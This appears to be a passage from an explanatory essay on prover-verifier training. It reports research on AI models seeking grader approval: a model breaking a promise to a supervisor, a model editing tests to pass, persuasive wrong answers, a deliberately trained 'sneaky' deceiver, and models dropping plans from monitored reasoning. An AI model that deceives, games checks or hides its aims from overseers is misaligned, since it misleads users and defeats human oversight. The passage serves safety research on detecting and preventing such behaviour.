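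This works only if something marks the persuasive wrong answers as wrong. An answer key can, because no argument affects it. Human grades are less reliable. If hurried graders had labelled the data in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the verifier would have learned to accept many of the most misleading answers as correct. Expert graders with plenty of time are a better standard, but Huang and colleagues found that even the graders of olympiad proofs had missed critical errors.

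### Aiming for the grader's approval

A model that has learned to persuade may have no representation of its grader and may simply write in a style that earned reward. By contrast, a reward-seeking model, as Meinke (2026) defines it in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, actively reasons about what would lead to high reward and acts accordingly. He defines reward hacking as getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. In one of his examples, a model considers writing a program that only appears to work, concludes that the grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. This is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and the result looks exactly like good behaviour.

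In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell the two motives apart. They changed what a model had learned about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

To do this, they generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained the model on them. One set might state that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents that stated the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the model couldn't learn its response by imitation. The measure is

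$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's programs have feature $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second term the preferences are swapped. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model sides with the users.

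The two parties need to want different things. In early trials, the documents mentioned only one party, and models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model might then write comprehensions either to please the grader or because it assumed that users liked them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between the early and late stages, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later models had only become better at absorbing documents.

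Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
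| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Documents stating that honesty earned reward made it keep its word, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on the grader.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to edit the tests instead of solving the task. On short Python problems, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

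The rise during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce the rise with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

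#### Would a learning verifier help?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

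Training on more kinds of task might favor a general habit of asking what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind. If training spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind has 1,000 chances to be reinforced, but with 1,000 kinds it has only 10. The general habit could be reinforced in all 10,000 updates in both cases.

Højmark and colleagues did not compare a fixed grader with one that learns alongside the model, and Apollo Research's framework is about reinforcement learning in general. Applying their work to a verifier game is therefore an inference, and it could go either way. Retraining the verifier might encourage reward-seeking, because a prover that works out what the current verifier rewards can keep earning reward in every round, while one that simply ends every story with a sunset loses its advantage once the verifier learns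 to ignore sunsets. Retraining might also discourage reward-seeking if it leads the verifier to make fewer mistakes, since a prover would then gain less by working out what the verifier rewards instead of solving the problem.

The design of the game probably also affects what the prover learns. OpenAI's algorithm starts each round with a fresh copy of the prover, so a habit learned in one round can't carry over to the next. DeepSeek starts its prover from the verifier's weights, which may give the prover detailed information about how the grading works.

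Even with a perfect verifier, the prover might learn to seek approval rather than correctness. If the verifier accepts all correct answers and no others, provers with either goal will write the same answers and earn the same reward. They would differ only where the grader is absent or easier to fool, and training doesn't show how they would behave there.

### Errors that neither player notices

Suppose a proof relies on a false theorem that both the prover and the verifier treat as true. The verifier accepts the proof, and the update makes the prover more likely to repeat the error. An answer key would reveal the problem if the error led to a wrong final answer. Without an answer key, the game can't correct the error, and DeepSeek's automatic labels have the same weakness. In RLAC, a critic that makes the same mistake as the prover won't pick out the claim for the tool to look up.

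This matters because models' mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The correlation between models' errors was substantially higher if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, and also if both were accurate. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are nearly right and can mislead any capable model. The effect on a verifier game is the same, because both players are likely to make such errors.

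The finding about accuracy is more worrying, because developers can choose a verifier from another family but will usually want a capable one. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when allowed more effort. However, the paper measures errors against human ratings, so some of the shared errors may reflect disagreement among the raters or conventions that nobody had explained to the judges.

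Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.8% of errors. But if half of each judge's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 10%, and adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring the rate below that. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise finds that extra judges help less than their number suggests. It adds that an internally consistent shared error contains no contradiction for a consistency check to detect.

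Some blind spots are easier to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to an error in their own output and to the same kind of error when it appears to come from someone else. The average "blind spot" for their own errors was 64.5%. Making the model continue with a phrase that signals a correction reduced this by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not do so unprompted. This supports giving the answer to a separate verifier, even one with the same weights, because the answer then appears to come from someone else. It does not help with errors that the model would accept in anyone's work.

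The most direct remedy is to send a random sample of the accepted answers to an outside check. The sample should be random because judges who share a blind spot can agree on a wrong answer, and checking only the answers they disagree on would miss it. If 2% of accepted proofs contain an error that neither player can see, checking 200 random ones gives a 98% chance of finding at least one. The verifier can then train on it, though a few examples may not be enough to teach it to recognize that kind of mistake in general.

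### Training a deceiver on purpose

In OpenAI's algorithm, the sneaky role exists to produce convincing errors for the verifier to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it could also help train critics. Researchers who train critics often need solutions with planted errors, so that they know what the critic should find. A trained sneaky prover could plant them automatically, and since its errors became subtler over the rounds, the critic would get harder practice.

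Planted errors may differ from the ones models make by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on two models. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people through RLHF. A critic might do better because it reads the answer instead of the internal activity, but one trained on a sneaky prover's errors still needs testing on ordinary errors.

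Training the sneaky role also leaves the developer with a model that is good at deceiving. In the OpenAI experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky and helpful provers were the same model with different instructions, so anyone who could supply the sneaky instructions could use it to write convincing falsehoods. The model might also deceive when nobody has asked it to. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to cheat increased its misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Explicitly requesting the cheating in the training prompt reduced this effect but did not always prevent it. OpenAI's sneaky instructions do ask for a flawed solution, which should offer some protection, but Kirchner and colleagues did not report testing whether deception spread to the helpful role.

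It would be safer to train the sneaky prover as a separate model and delete it afterwards. This is feasible, since Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack their finished verifiers, but it means training a second large model. It could also make the game less useful, because separate models might develop different styles even more easily than the two roles did under the gated reward. Leaving out the sneaky role avoids these problems, but OpenAI's score-only prover learned to write convincing wrong solutions anyway.

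### Pressure on the reasoning text

A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where a developer may see its aims. In Højmark and colleagues' honesty test, the late o3 model often wrote that it would break its promise because it expected the grader to reward finishing the task. A developer who read this would know something had gone wrong.

Suppose the verifier reads the prover's reasoning as well as its answer, and gives a low score to any mention of a plan to fool it. The prover can raise its reward by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. The verifier sees the same clean text in both cases, so both changes earn the same reward, and leaving the plan out of the text may be easier to learn. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training reasoning to be legible carries this risk and could worsen deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding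 a different aim.

Reasoning text is already an incomplete record of a model's thinking. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Training that penalises mentions of the grader would probably make the record less complete.

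The main response is to separate reasoning from explanation, as Kim and Lee did with their solver and translator. Training then doesn't reward the solver for making its reasoning look innocent, and developers can check that reasoning for warning signs, as long as they don't use those signs in the training reward.

The reward for the final answer still shapes the reasoning that leads to it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, shows through an analysis of incentives that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. For example, suppose a solver cannot prove a difficult step. If it admits this, the proof fails. If it convinces itself that the step is obvious, the verifier may accept the proof 30% of the time, and each acceptance makes that line of thought more likely. A developer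 who read the unscored reasoning would find a bad argument that the solver had learned to accept, but no plan to deceive anyone.
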